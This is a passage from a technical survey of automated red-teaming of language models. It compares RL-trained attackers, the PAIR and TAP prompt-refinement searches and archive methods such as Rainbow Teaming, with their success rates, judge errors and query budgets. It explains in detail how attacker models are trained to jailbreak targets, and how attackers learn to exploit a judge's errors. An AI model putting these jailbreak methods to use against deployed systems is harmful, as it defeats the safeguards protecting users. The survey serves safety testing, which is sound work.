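With β = 0.1, the probability of a prompt that always succeeds rises by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to that of one that always fails. Two prompts that succeed equally often keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the original model, so in theory the objective preserves variety among equally good prompts.

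### The group-relative update

Many recent studies use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). Like the algorithm in the crosswalk study, it follows a policy gradient, but it estimates the advantage by comparing prompts with each other. The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and prompt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

with both statistics taken over the group. Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1 and one prompt in eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the success gets +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If four of the eight succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a prompt receives the prompt's advantage, so a single update can't tell which words made the difference.

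### When nearly every prompt fails

If one prompt in 1,000 succeeds, a group of eight prompts has a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of containing a success. In the other groups, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker gets no training signal. Getting one useful group takes about 125 groups, or 1,000 replies from the target. Larger groups don't help, because a group of 16 contains a success about twice as often but needs twice as many replies. Very easy goals cause the same problem, since at a 90% success rate, 43% of groups of eight contain only successes.

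*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports measurements for groups of 16. At the start of training, about 4% of prompts succeeded and 39% of groups had a learning signal. By the end, these figures had risen to 40% and 89%. If all goals were equally hard, 50% of groups would have had a learning signal at the start and almost 100% at the end. Successes evidently cluster on certain goals, so the attacker gets the least training on the hardest ones.

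One remedy is to have the judge grade replies on a scale. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the judge grades each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance a, harm c and detail d, and the reward is a(c + d)/200. A relevant but harmless reply scores higher than a refusal, so even a group of eight failures can produce a training signal. But dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards magnifies small differences. If seven replies get 0 and one gets 0.01, that one has an advantage of +2.6, the same as if it had been a complete success. Early in training, the attacker therefore learns mostly from small differences in the judge's grades, which are presumably the least reliable.

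Another remedy is to start with an easier task. AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, first trains the attacker to write single prompts, then trains it on conversations of up to three turns.

A better starting model also helps. Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, first fine-tuned a small attacker on known attack prompts. This attacker succeeded in only 8% of attempts against Gemma 3 4B, but at that rate about half of all groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Further training raised the success rate to 79%.

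Removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it a good attacker. Before any training as attackers, Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 59% of goals from the AdvBench test set in conversations with GPT-4.1, and a version without refusals succeeded on 53%.

### Success rates with AdvGRPO

The AdvGRPO attackers were trained against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps. The table gives their success rates against GPT-4.1 before and after training, on held-out AdvBench goals and on a second test set, HarmBench.

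| Attacker | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one prompt | 15.8% | 72.5% | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversation | 27.5% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, one prompt | 0.0% | 79.1% | 0.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one prompt | 23.3% | 79.1% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, conversation | 59.1% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 91.0% |

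Qwen3.5-9B started near zero because it recognised the task and refused. An extra reward for reasoning that stayed on the task gave it a training signal, and after about ten steps it began to improve quickly.

The strongest baseline was SEMA, an attacker also trained with GRPO that writes all its turns in advance. With the same 14B model, SEMA reached 92.5% on AdvBench and 84.5% on HarmBench. AdvGRPO's 6.5-point lead on HarmBench is about the margin of error for 200 goals. The gain from conversation is clearer, but some of it is possible without training, since attackers with fixed weights can also learn within a conversation.

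### Loss of variety

An attacker can achieve a high success rate by reusing one way to break the target for every goal, but the developers then learn about only one weakness. Hong and colleagues say this happens because training reinforces whatever already works and the reward doesn't favour prompts that the attacker hasn't tried before.

How much variety the prompts lose depends on the set-up. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues trained attackers from Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The best one raised the success rate on the training goals from 34% to 85%. Successful prompts from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models, but among the trained models, the more successful ones also produced more varied prompts.

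The loss was probably small because much of the variety came from the attacker's inputs. Each of the 36,220 training inputs contained a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise it. AdvGRPO didn't vary the attacker's instructions in this way, and its single-prompt attacker almost always ended up using the same kind of fictional framing.

Tava measured the loss of variety during training, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as a target that was itself learning to refuse. Variety is the average distance between the embeddings of prompts for the same goal, divided by its value for the untrained attacker, so 1 means no loss. After 24 updates, the three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while success on the first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, variety first rose to peaks of 1.41 and 1.66, so a check early in training would have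 missed the later loss.

### Where the variety is lost

A second study from November 2026, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the training: the original, one with a frozen target, and one with the attacker's learning rate halved. The success rates are for prompts tested against the original target.

| Version | Variety after 12 updates | Variety after 24 updates | Success after 24 updates |
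|---|---|---|---|
| Target also learns | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

Training the target delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it. The lower learning rate seems mainly to have slowed everything down. At equal success rates between 40% and 60%, the version with the lower rate was less varied than the original. Each version ran only once, and chance differences were large. The first two versions had identical settings for two updates, yet their variety differed by 0.16 after those updates.

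Successful prompts were less varied than the attacker's prompts overall from the first update onward. Prompts that resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, even with a frozen target. By the end of the original version, 83% to 88% of the training prompts began with the same four words.

GRPO can make one kind of prompt dominate even if it succeeds only modestly more often than the others. Late in that run, prompts with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. If 85% of a group uses the common opening, the mean reward is 0.605, and the other prompts have an average advantage of about −0.17 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Tava measured averages of −0.12 to −0.18. Training was therefore making the other prompts rarer, although they worked about half the time.

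The drift penalty was too weak to stop this. Tava used β = 0.005. In the formula for the best possible attacker, that value means a success rate ten percentage points higher multiplies a prompt's relative probability by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it has the same effect as at least halving β.

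Tava concludes that the loss arises between the judge's score and the attacker's next prompts, and suggests changing the reward. The study didn't test such a change, so its explanation is based on correlations. It also doesn't show whether the favoured prompts exploit a weakness in the target or a preference of the judge.

### Rewarding randomness and novelty

The simplest change is to reward the attacker for choosing tokens more randomly, which is called an entropy bonus. When *Learning to Attack and Defend* added one, the average distance between prompts rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, and the attacker's success rate fell from 84% to 73%. The attacker varied its wording and some details of the setting, but nearly all its prompts still relied on a fictional or professional pretext. A larger bonus made the text incoherent.

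Hong and colleagues reward the attacker directly for novelty. Their objective adds an entropy bonus and two terms that compare each prompt with all earlier ones, one by shared word sequences and the other by sentence embeddings, so the attacker earns less for repeating a prompt. Against GPT-2, this produced much more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning, with about the same success rate. Against Dolly-7B, which follows instructions, it improved both variety and success rate.

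Those targets were easy to break. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same kind of bonus on Gemma-2b-it, a model with safety training, and none of the prompts succeeded. The cause may be sparse rewards, since the attacker earns the novelty bonus for any unusual prompt but almost never earns the reward for success.

Padmakumar and colleagues gave the attacker a bonus for writing prompts unlike a fixed set from the untrained model, with mixed results. In one configuration, the attacker became more varied than the untrained model, and did better on new goals but slightly worse on the training goals. In the configuration that had worked best without the bonus, training collapsed. An attacker could also earn the full bonus by repeating one prompt that is far from the fixed set.

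### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, are trained to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, a GFlowNet should write them about 42%, 38% and 21% of the time, while an attacker that only maximises reward should always write the first.

The training minimises

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

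where R(x) is the reward, including a factor for how natural the prompt is, and Z is a constant that the program learns along the way. If L(x) is zero for every prompt, then π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the desired proportion. A prompt that the attacker writes too often has a log π(x) that is too high, so training makes it rarer even if it always succeeds.

Yun and colleagues use R(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), the same distribution that ordinary reinforcement learning with a drift penalty should reach, but they train the attacker differently. A standard policy gradient uses only the attacker's latest prompts, so once the attacker stops writing a certain kind of prompt, training provides no more information about that kind. The GFlowNet loss can be applied to any stored prompt, including successes that the attacker no longer produces.

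Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it and tested 1,024 prompts from each attacker on ten other models. The rates are per prompt, not per goal.

| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Policy gradient with novelty bonus | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet with second stage | 85% | 23–77% |

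REINFORCE had collapsed to practically a single prompt, which explains its all-or-nothing results. Its 98% amounts to one successful test repeated 1,024 times.

The GFlowNet did poorly on its own, and Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training had made rewards too sparse. Their second stage retrains the original model on the successful prompts from the first, all weighted equally. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, both stages together took about 44 hours, compared with 127 for REINFORCE. All these targets are now old, but Ozcam and colleagues got their gain on Gemma 3 with the same two stages, and their prompts became more varied as the success rate rose.

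### Training against a changing target

Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNets also converge on easy weaknesses. Many of the generated prompts were differently worded requests for the same kind of private information. Embedding distances had overstated the variety, so Yun and colleagues also compared the categories of harm that a safety classifier assigned to the prompts.

Active Attacks removes the target's weaknesses as the attacker finds them. After each round of training, it fine-tunes the target to refuse the successful prompts and resets the attacker to its original weights. The old prompts no longer earn a reward, so the reset attacker has to find others. After about five rounds, a final attacker is trained on the prompts from all rounds. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target, the repeated fine-tuning added 6% to the training time.

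To compare Active Attacks with a plain GFlowNet, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the target on each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on plain GFlowNet prompts, while the plain GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but that ratio compares results from two different tests and is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The 31% is the useful figure, since it shows that the plain GFlowNet had missed many weaknesses.

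Differences in training can explain why Active Attacks seems to contradict Tava's finding that a changing target only delays the loss of variety. Tava's attacker kept its weights throughout, and each update of the target was small, with about 12 optimisation steps. Late in training, 57% to 65% of the attacker's prompts still succeeded against the updated target, so the attacker didn't need to change much. Active Attacks resets the attacker and pools the prompts from each round, so the collection can be varied even if the prompts within a round are similar.

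AdvGRPO can also train both the attacker and the target, switching between them every ten steps. On harmful goals, the target's reward is 1 minus the attacker's. Half of the target's training requests are harmless ones that it should answer, so refusing everything is not its best strategy. The attacker has to be good from the start, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. If the target improves faster than the attacker, nearly all attacks fail and the sparse-reward problem returns.

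With a 14B attacker, AdvGRPO training reduced the rate of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. A rival method, AdvGame, also reached 4.7% with a 7B attacker, while AdvGRPO reached 8.1% at that size. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts written by people, AdvGRPO's best target failed 24.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for AdvGame. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that the AdvGRPO attacker's narrow range of attacks left the target unprepared for other styles.

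### Judges that reward the wrong thing

Training makes a judge's errors worse, because it teaches the attacker to write more of the prompts that the judge overrates.

In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues used a malware detector that checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a script, and the detector counted ordinary code as a success. After switching to many goals and a language model as judge, they saw little of this in the samples they read. AdvGRPO needed fixed rules against similar tricks. One sets the attacker's prompt reward to zero if the attacker answers the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt, and another penalises a target that evades the judge by switching languages.

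Measuring success with a different judge from the one used in training offers some protection against counting prompts that exploit the judge's errors rather than make the target fail. AdvGRPO trained on grades from GPT-4.1 and measured success with a separate classifier. Lee and colleagues, Yun and colleagues, and Tava each used one classifier for both training and measurement, so their success rates may include such prompts.

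### New goals and new targets

How well a trained attacker handles new goals depends on how similar they are to its training goals. AdvGRPO trained only on AdvBench goals and did just as well on HarmBench, which contains similar kinds of harmful requests. Padmakumar and colleagues used training goals that were mostly kinds of offensive text and new goals that mostly concerned code, such as making the target import software packages that don't exist. Their chosen attacker, which did best on the training goals, succeeded 29% of the time on the new ones, compared with 21% for the untrained model. This gain was far smaller than on the training goals. An attacker trained against a different target reached 38% on the new goals. On some new goals, success peaked after the first pass through the training data, a sign of overfitting.

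Attackers transfer better to new targets when they can read the targets' replies. When AdvGRPO's 14B attacker had one prompt per goal on HarmBench, its success rate was 11 to 18.5 percentage points lower against three smaller models than against GPT-4.1. In conversations, the drop was only 2.5 to 9 points, and the success rate stayed between 82% and 88.5%. The ship-testing policy, however, lost most of its effectiveness when a different version of the ship's software turned the ship the other way. Language models from different developers probably share more weaknesses than those two versions of the software did.

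## Attacker models that revise a prompt after each reply

An attacker model can also improve its prompts without any change to its weights. It reads its earlier prompts, the target's replies and the judge's scores, then writes a revised prompt. A tester therefore needs only a capable language model and text access to the target. But this history is kept in the attacker's context, the text it reads before it writes, so what it learns is lost with the context unless someone saves it.

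### PAIR: many short chains

The best-known method of this kind is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced. One chain repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes a prompt, along with a short note on how to improve on the last one.
2. The target replies to that prompt alone, without seeing the earlier attempts.
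3. The judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure.
4. If it doesn't, the prompt, the reply and the score join the attacker's context.

Suppose a developer has told a chatbot to answer only in French, and a tester wants to know whether users can get it to answer in English. The attacker model first asks a question in English and gets a French reply. It then asks for a bilingual glossary, and the reply contains a few English words. The third prompt can build on that partial success.

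PAIR runs several chains in parallel, so the tester must divide the query budget between the number of chains and their length. Chao and colleagues settled on 30 chains of at most three prompts each, or up to 90 queries per goal. Successes were most likely on the first or second prompt of a chain, and chains of more than 50 prompts did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. The recommended setting is thus mostly a broad search with fresh starts, since the first prompt in each chain uses no feedback and at most two revisions follow.

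On the 100 goals in the JailbreakBench test set, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna, 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama-2 and never on Claude 2. Those models are long outdated, but the method is still in use. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used PAIR to refine its prompts after the unrevised versions had failed.

### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate chains with a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes four revisions of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model then removes the revisions that have drifted from the goal, so they are never sent to the target. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. The search ends if a reply scores 10. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, each with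 its own history, for up to ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes it as beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

The first round has 4 prompts, the second has 16 and each later round has at most 40, so a full run sends at most 340 queries. The table compares TAP with PAIR on 50 AdvBench goals, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge.

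| Target | PAIR, success | PAIR, average queries | TAP, success | TAP, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on the three GPT models and used fewer queries. Its lead on Claude 3 Opus is harder to interpret because some of it may come from extra attempts. TAP used almost 120 queries there, while PAIR was apparently limited to 60, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama-2, where it never succeeded. The query counts exclude calls to the attacker and the evaluator.

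Mehrotra and colleagues then removed parts of the method, with GPT-4-Turbo as the target. Without the off-topic check, success fell from 84% to 72%, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though they ran the search 40 times per goal and counted the goal as a success if any run succeeded. But in the published algorithm, a search without branches ends at its first off-topic prompt, so some of these runs may have stopped before they could revise much. Both reduced versions kept the feedback, so this experiment doesn't show whether the feedback helps.

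### An archive of prompts

PAIR and TAP look for one prompt that achieves one goal, but a developer who wants an overview of a model's weaknesses needs many different prompts. To find them, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each type. Its archive is a grid with ten risk categories on one axis and ten attack styles on the other, and each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

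In each iteration, the program picks a prompt from the archive at random and a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A *mutator*, a language model with fixed weights, rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target replies, and a judge compares the reply with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The cell keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful reply. The mutator never receives the target's replies, so they affect the search only by determining which prompts stay in the archive.

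After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archived prompts worked on Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna. These rates can't be compared with PAIR's, because the mutator may choose any request that fits a cell's category. The same method achieved 41 of JailbreakBench's 100 fixed goals according to one classifier and 7 according to another. PAIR with the same language model achieved 11 and 1, although it wrote twice as many prompts.

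The similarity check helps keep the prompts varied. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of shared wording among the prompts also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search had copied a few effective prompts into many cells.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each archive cell hold many prompts and scores every candidate separately instead of comparing pairs. Against Ministral-8B it collected 10,418 different prompts. The original method collected 100, the most its archive could hold with one prompt in each of 100 cells, and the two collections had about the same variety of wording. On HarmBench, RainbowPlus had an average attack success rate of 81.1% across 12 models, 3.9 percentage points above its closest rival, AutoDAN-Turbo. Its clearer advantage was speed, as it took 1.45 hours instead of 13.5. *Diversifying Toxicity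 Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Desell, 2026) still describes it as an open question how such searches can systematically maintain variety and avoid converging on one kind of prompt.

### Agents that save what they learn

Newer systems give the attacker a memory that carries over from one goal to the next. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) records the past success of known attack methods and uses the record to choose and combine them. Its best combination succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 60% for PAIR alone, but it was the best of many, so part of its lead may be luck.

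PIMiner, the system in *Agent Against Agent* (2026), keeps three kinds of notes: the attempts on the current test case, condensed lessons from earlier cases in the same data set, and a library of strategies for use on any target. After each data set, a separate component analyses the results and updates the library. In the study, the strategies transferred well to other targets and other attacker models. Other attackers can use these strategies because they are written down, whereas what a trained attacker has learnt is stored in its weights.

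In *AutoRISE*, an agent rewrites the program that generates the attacks. This worked better than letting the agent choose from a library of strategies, which worked better than letting it adjust only numerical settings. The comparison used a single target, GPT-4.1.

### Revision compared with independent attempts

More attempts raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from them. A method with a 1% chance per attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts, PAIR's full budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore argue that success rates for one attempt and for the best of many measure different things. To show that revision helps, a study has to compare it with the same number of independent prompts from the same attacker.

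Sending the same prompt repeatedly, without revising it, is a strong baseline. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 100 times. A language model grading the replies by written criteria found no failures with one reply per request. With 100 replies, it found at least one failure for half of the requests, although some replies were incoherent or off topic. PAIR, with at most nine replies per request, produced failures for 8% of requests on the same model with the same judge.

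How quickly repeated sampling improves depends on how much the goals differ in difficulty. If θ is the chance of success per attempt for a given goal, then

success rate after N attempts = 1 − average of (1 − θ)ᴺ

with the average taken over the goals. Easy goals succeed early, and the hard ones that remain slow the curve down. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which samples many variations of a request, fitted a power law to this curve, −log(success rate) = aN⁻ᵇ, and used it to predict results from a tenth of the samples. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread of θ directly, while *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the data don't follow a clean power law. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the count of attempts means little unless the attempts really differ. It recommends reporting what share of the replies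 are distinct.

In the most direct test of feedback in red teaming, revising prompts worked less well than making independent attempts. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind gave an attacker ten turns per goal and told it after each turn whether its prompt had got past a monitor and whether the target had failed. They ran 20 searches for each of 100 goals, then used the first-turn successes to calculate how often the same number of independent first turns would have succeeded. Independent attempts did better at every length from two turns to ten. When the attacker was shown successful and failed prompts from other searches, revision did better, but by a negligible margin.

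If anything, their calculation underestimates how often independent sampling succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a 2% chance of success. At least one of ten attempts will succeed 18% of the time, but estimating that rate from 20 first turns gives only 15% on average, because two thirds of such samples contain no successes and give an estimate of zero.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two small attackers and swapped the judge that gives feedback. Better judges more often picked out the best prompt afterwards, but the share of goals with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed. This is indirect evidence that more accurate scores did not help these attackers write better prompts.

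OpenAI's result was the opposite of Google DeepMind's. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) mainly describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but it also reports tests of one with fixed weights. The fixed-weight attacker tried to make a model from the GPT-5 series disobey its developer's instructions. With the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it revised its prompt after each reply than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

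Revision also did better in studies of related tasks. In *Mastermind* (2026), agents try to reproduce known software flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 23.5% of 200 tasks at the first attempt. Within eight attempts, it succeeded on 63.0% when the attempts were independent and 77.0% with revision. If all tasks had been equally hard, eight independent attempts would have reached 88%. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that refining the prompt beat repeated sampling on security puzzles.

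A likely explanation is the amount of information in the feedback. A failed program produces an error message that points to the mistake, and OpenAI's attacker could see everything the target did, along with its token probabilities and judges' comments. A refusal often contains no hint of what to change. The attackers also differed in ability, and no study has varied the two factors separately. Until one does, a tester should try both versions on a sample of goals before running long chains.

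Some reported gains from refinement combine the effects of revising prompts and selecting the better ones. In *AutoRed* (2025), refined prompts succeeded 61.5% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 6.0% for the originals. But the refined group included only prompts that had reached a minimum score, while the originals had low scores. This selection would have raised the success rate even if refinement had no effect.

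### How the attacker's ability changes success

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with PAIR, TAP and two other methods. Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. For the typical target, the results follow

logit(success rate) = 1.73 · (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79

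where a and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The success rate is for the best of the four methods with up to 25 attempts. Their strongest attacker scored about 62%. By this formula, it should succeed on 68% of goals against a target that scores 40%, on 31% against an equal and on 9% against a target that scores 80%.

The formula describes a correlation, and better safety training could account for part of the decline, since more capable targets are usually newer. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predict. The attacker's success correlated most closely with its results on social-science questions, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that skill at persuasion is the reason.

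Newer attacker models can reason before they write. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models as attackers in conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests, and reports an overall success rate of 97.14%. That is 68 out of 70, which suggests that a request counted as a success if it worked for any of the 36 attacker-target pairs. If so, the figure doesn't measure how often a typical pair succeeds.

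A capable model can still be a poor attacker if it refuses the task. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 was the largest of three attackers but the least successful, at 69% compared with 88% for Mixtral. They suspect its safety training was the cause. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attackers to remove refusals, so their formula doesn't apply to models as released. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* had to switch off its attacker's reasoning because it led to refusals. Testers may therefore have to accept a less capable attacker to avoid refusals.

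### Errors by the judge

A search that stops at the first reply judged a success may stop at a false positive. For PAIR, Chao and colleagues chose a judge that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies in a test set. If such errors were independent, 90 harmless replies would have a 99.9% chance of containing at least one false positive. But the judge found almost no successes when PAIR was run on Llama-2 and Claude 2, so the errors can't be independent. They must be concentrated on certain kinds of reply, probably ones that seem to comply but contain nothing harmful. An attacker that revises its prompts to get a higher score could steer the target into giving such replies.

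Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score a small version of PAIR that ran three chains of three prompts each. The last column shows the results for the original requests, each sent once.

| Target | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language-model judge | Original requests, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 88% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 44% | 34% | 24% |
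| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 34% | 20% | 0% |

On Vicuna, the language-model judge counts PAIR as succeeding on only five more of the 50 requests than the unmodified wording. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for checking the judges, so the table doesn't show which is most accurate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task identified 97% of the harmful replies, while three general language models identified between 6% and 65%. In *JailMeter* (2026), one judge identified 99% of the successful attacks, but only 29% of the replies it flagged were real successes.

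### No guarantee of progress

These methods don't ensure that a revised prompt is better than the one before. PAIR continues from its latest prompt even if an earlier one came closer to succeeding. TAP keeps the best of the new revisions but drops the prompts they were revised from, so its best score can fall from one round to the next. When every reply is a flat refusal, all the scores are equal, and TAP's choice of which prompts to keep is arbitrary. An archive is less prone to this because a new prompt replaces an old one only if the judge ranks it higher, but this protection is only as good as the judge's rankings. A failed search is also weak evidence about the target, since the attacker may have used all its attempts on variations of one idea.

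## How many trials each method needs under a fixed budget

A success rate means little without the budget used to achieve it. Engineers usually count simulations, red-teamers count queries to the target, and researchers who study token searches count forward passes or arithmetic operations. Each unit omits some of the resources a search uses, so changing the unit can reverse the ranking of two methods.

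### What to count

| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Simulations | The search method's own computation |
| Queries to the target | Calls to the attacker model and the judge |
| Forward passes | The size of the model and the length of the text |
| Floating-point operations | How well the work runs in parallel |
| Time | Differences in hardware |
| Distinct failures | Nothing by itself, but someone has to define "distinct" |

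Comparing methods by number of simulations favours Bayesian optimization, because the count leaves out the time spent fitting the Gaussian process and choosing the next trial. For this reason, *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) recommends Bayesian optimization only where each trial takes a long time. Suppose Bayesian optimization needs 100 trials and spends 2 seconds computing before each one, while random search needs 300 trials and has no such overhead. If one simulation takes t seconds, Bayesian optimization takes 100(t + 2) seconds and random search takes 300t. The two times are equal at t = 1, so random search finishes first if a simulation takes less than a second.

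Counting only queries to the target also leaves out calls to other models. On GPT-4, TAP averaged 28.8 queries per goal and PAIR 39.6, so TAP used 27% fewer. Each PAIR query involves three model calls, one each to the attacker, the target and the judge. TAP also checks every prompt for relevance, so each of its queries involves at least four. TAP therefore makes at least 115 calls per goal and PAIR about 119, a saving of 3% at most. Queries are still the right unit if the target is much more expensive than the other models, or if its provider limits how often a tester can call it.

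A forward pass takes more computation in a larger model. *Claudini* estimates 2N floating-point operations per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass, where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. One forward pass through a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about as many operations as ten through a model with 7 billion. An operation count also includes the work of a small draft model, which a count of the target's forward passes would omit. However, it doesn't show how much of the work can run in parallel. GCG can evaluate its 512 candidates together, while the gradient-free search that Rando and Vaiter tested compares five tokens at a time and may leave much of a graphics processor idle.

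Counting failures can also mislead. Tree search's huge lead in the flight-plan tests came mostly from repeated failures, so it matters little to someone who needs only one counterexample, or who needs to know the number of distinct faults to repair a system. Even when a comparison uses a single unit, the result can depend on how that unit is counted. In the crosswalk comparison, how much of the budget tree search appeared to use depended on whether each of its steps counted once or a hundred times.

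### When a trained attacker pays for itself

An attacker that revises its prompts pays roughly the same price for every goal. A trained attacker has one large cost at the start and a small one for each goal afterwards. Training is cheaper overall once the number of goals exceeds

n = training cost / (cost per goal of revision − cost per goal of the trained attacker)

In an invented example, training consists of 200 updates, each with 64 goals and eight prompts per goal, for a total of 102,400 queries. Revision uses 90 queries per goal, which is PAIR's full budget, and the trained attacker uses 10. The trained attacker therefore saves 80 queries per goal, and training breaks even after 102,400 / 80 = 1,280 goals. JailbreakBench has only 100 goals, so training an attacker just to run that test set once would use more queries than it saves.

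The break-even point is lower if the tester counts money. If each training query costs 0.2 cents, including the judge, and the graphics processors cost another $300, training costs about $505 in total. Revision needs a large attacker model and costs 1 cent per query, or 90 cents per goal. The trained attacker is small and costs 0.2 cents per query, or 2 cents per goal. It therefore saves 88 cents per goal and breaks even after 505 / 0.88, or about 574 goals, less than half as many as before.

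The formula assumes that both methods succeed equally often. If they don't, the tester can divide each method's cost per goal by that method's success rate, and n then counts failures found instead of goals attempted. The formula also assumes that the target stays the same. If every new version of the target requires full retraining, the 1,280 goals have to come from tests of that one version. If an attacker transfers well, as AdvGRPO's did in conversations, the tester can spread its training cost over several targets.

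The same calculation applies to driving and shipping. Training the policy to find collisions in the ship's collision-avoidance system took about 1.7 million simulated encounters. If CMA-ES needed 1,000 encounters to find a collision in each traffic situation and the trained policy needed only one or two, the two methods would use the same total number of encounters, including training, after about 1,700 situations. That is 17 times as many situations as the study used.

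### The 2026 falsification competition

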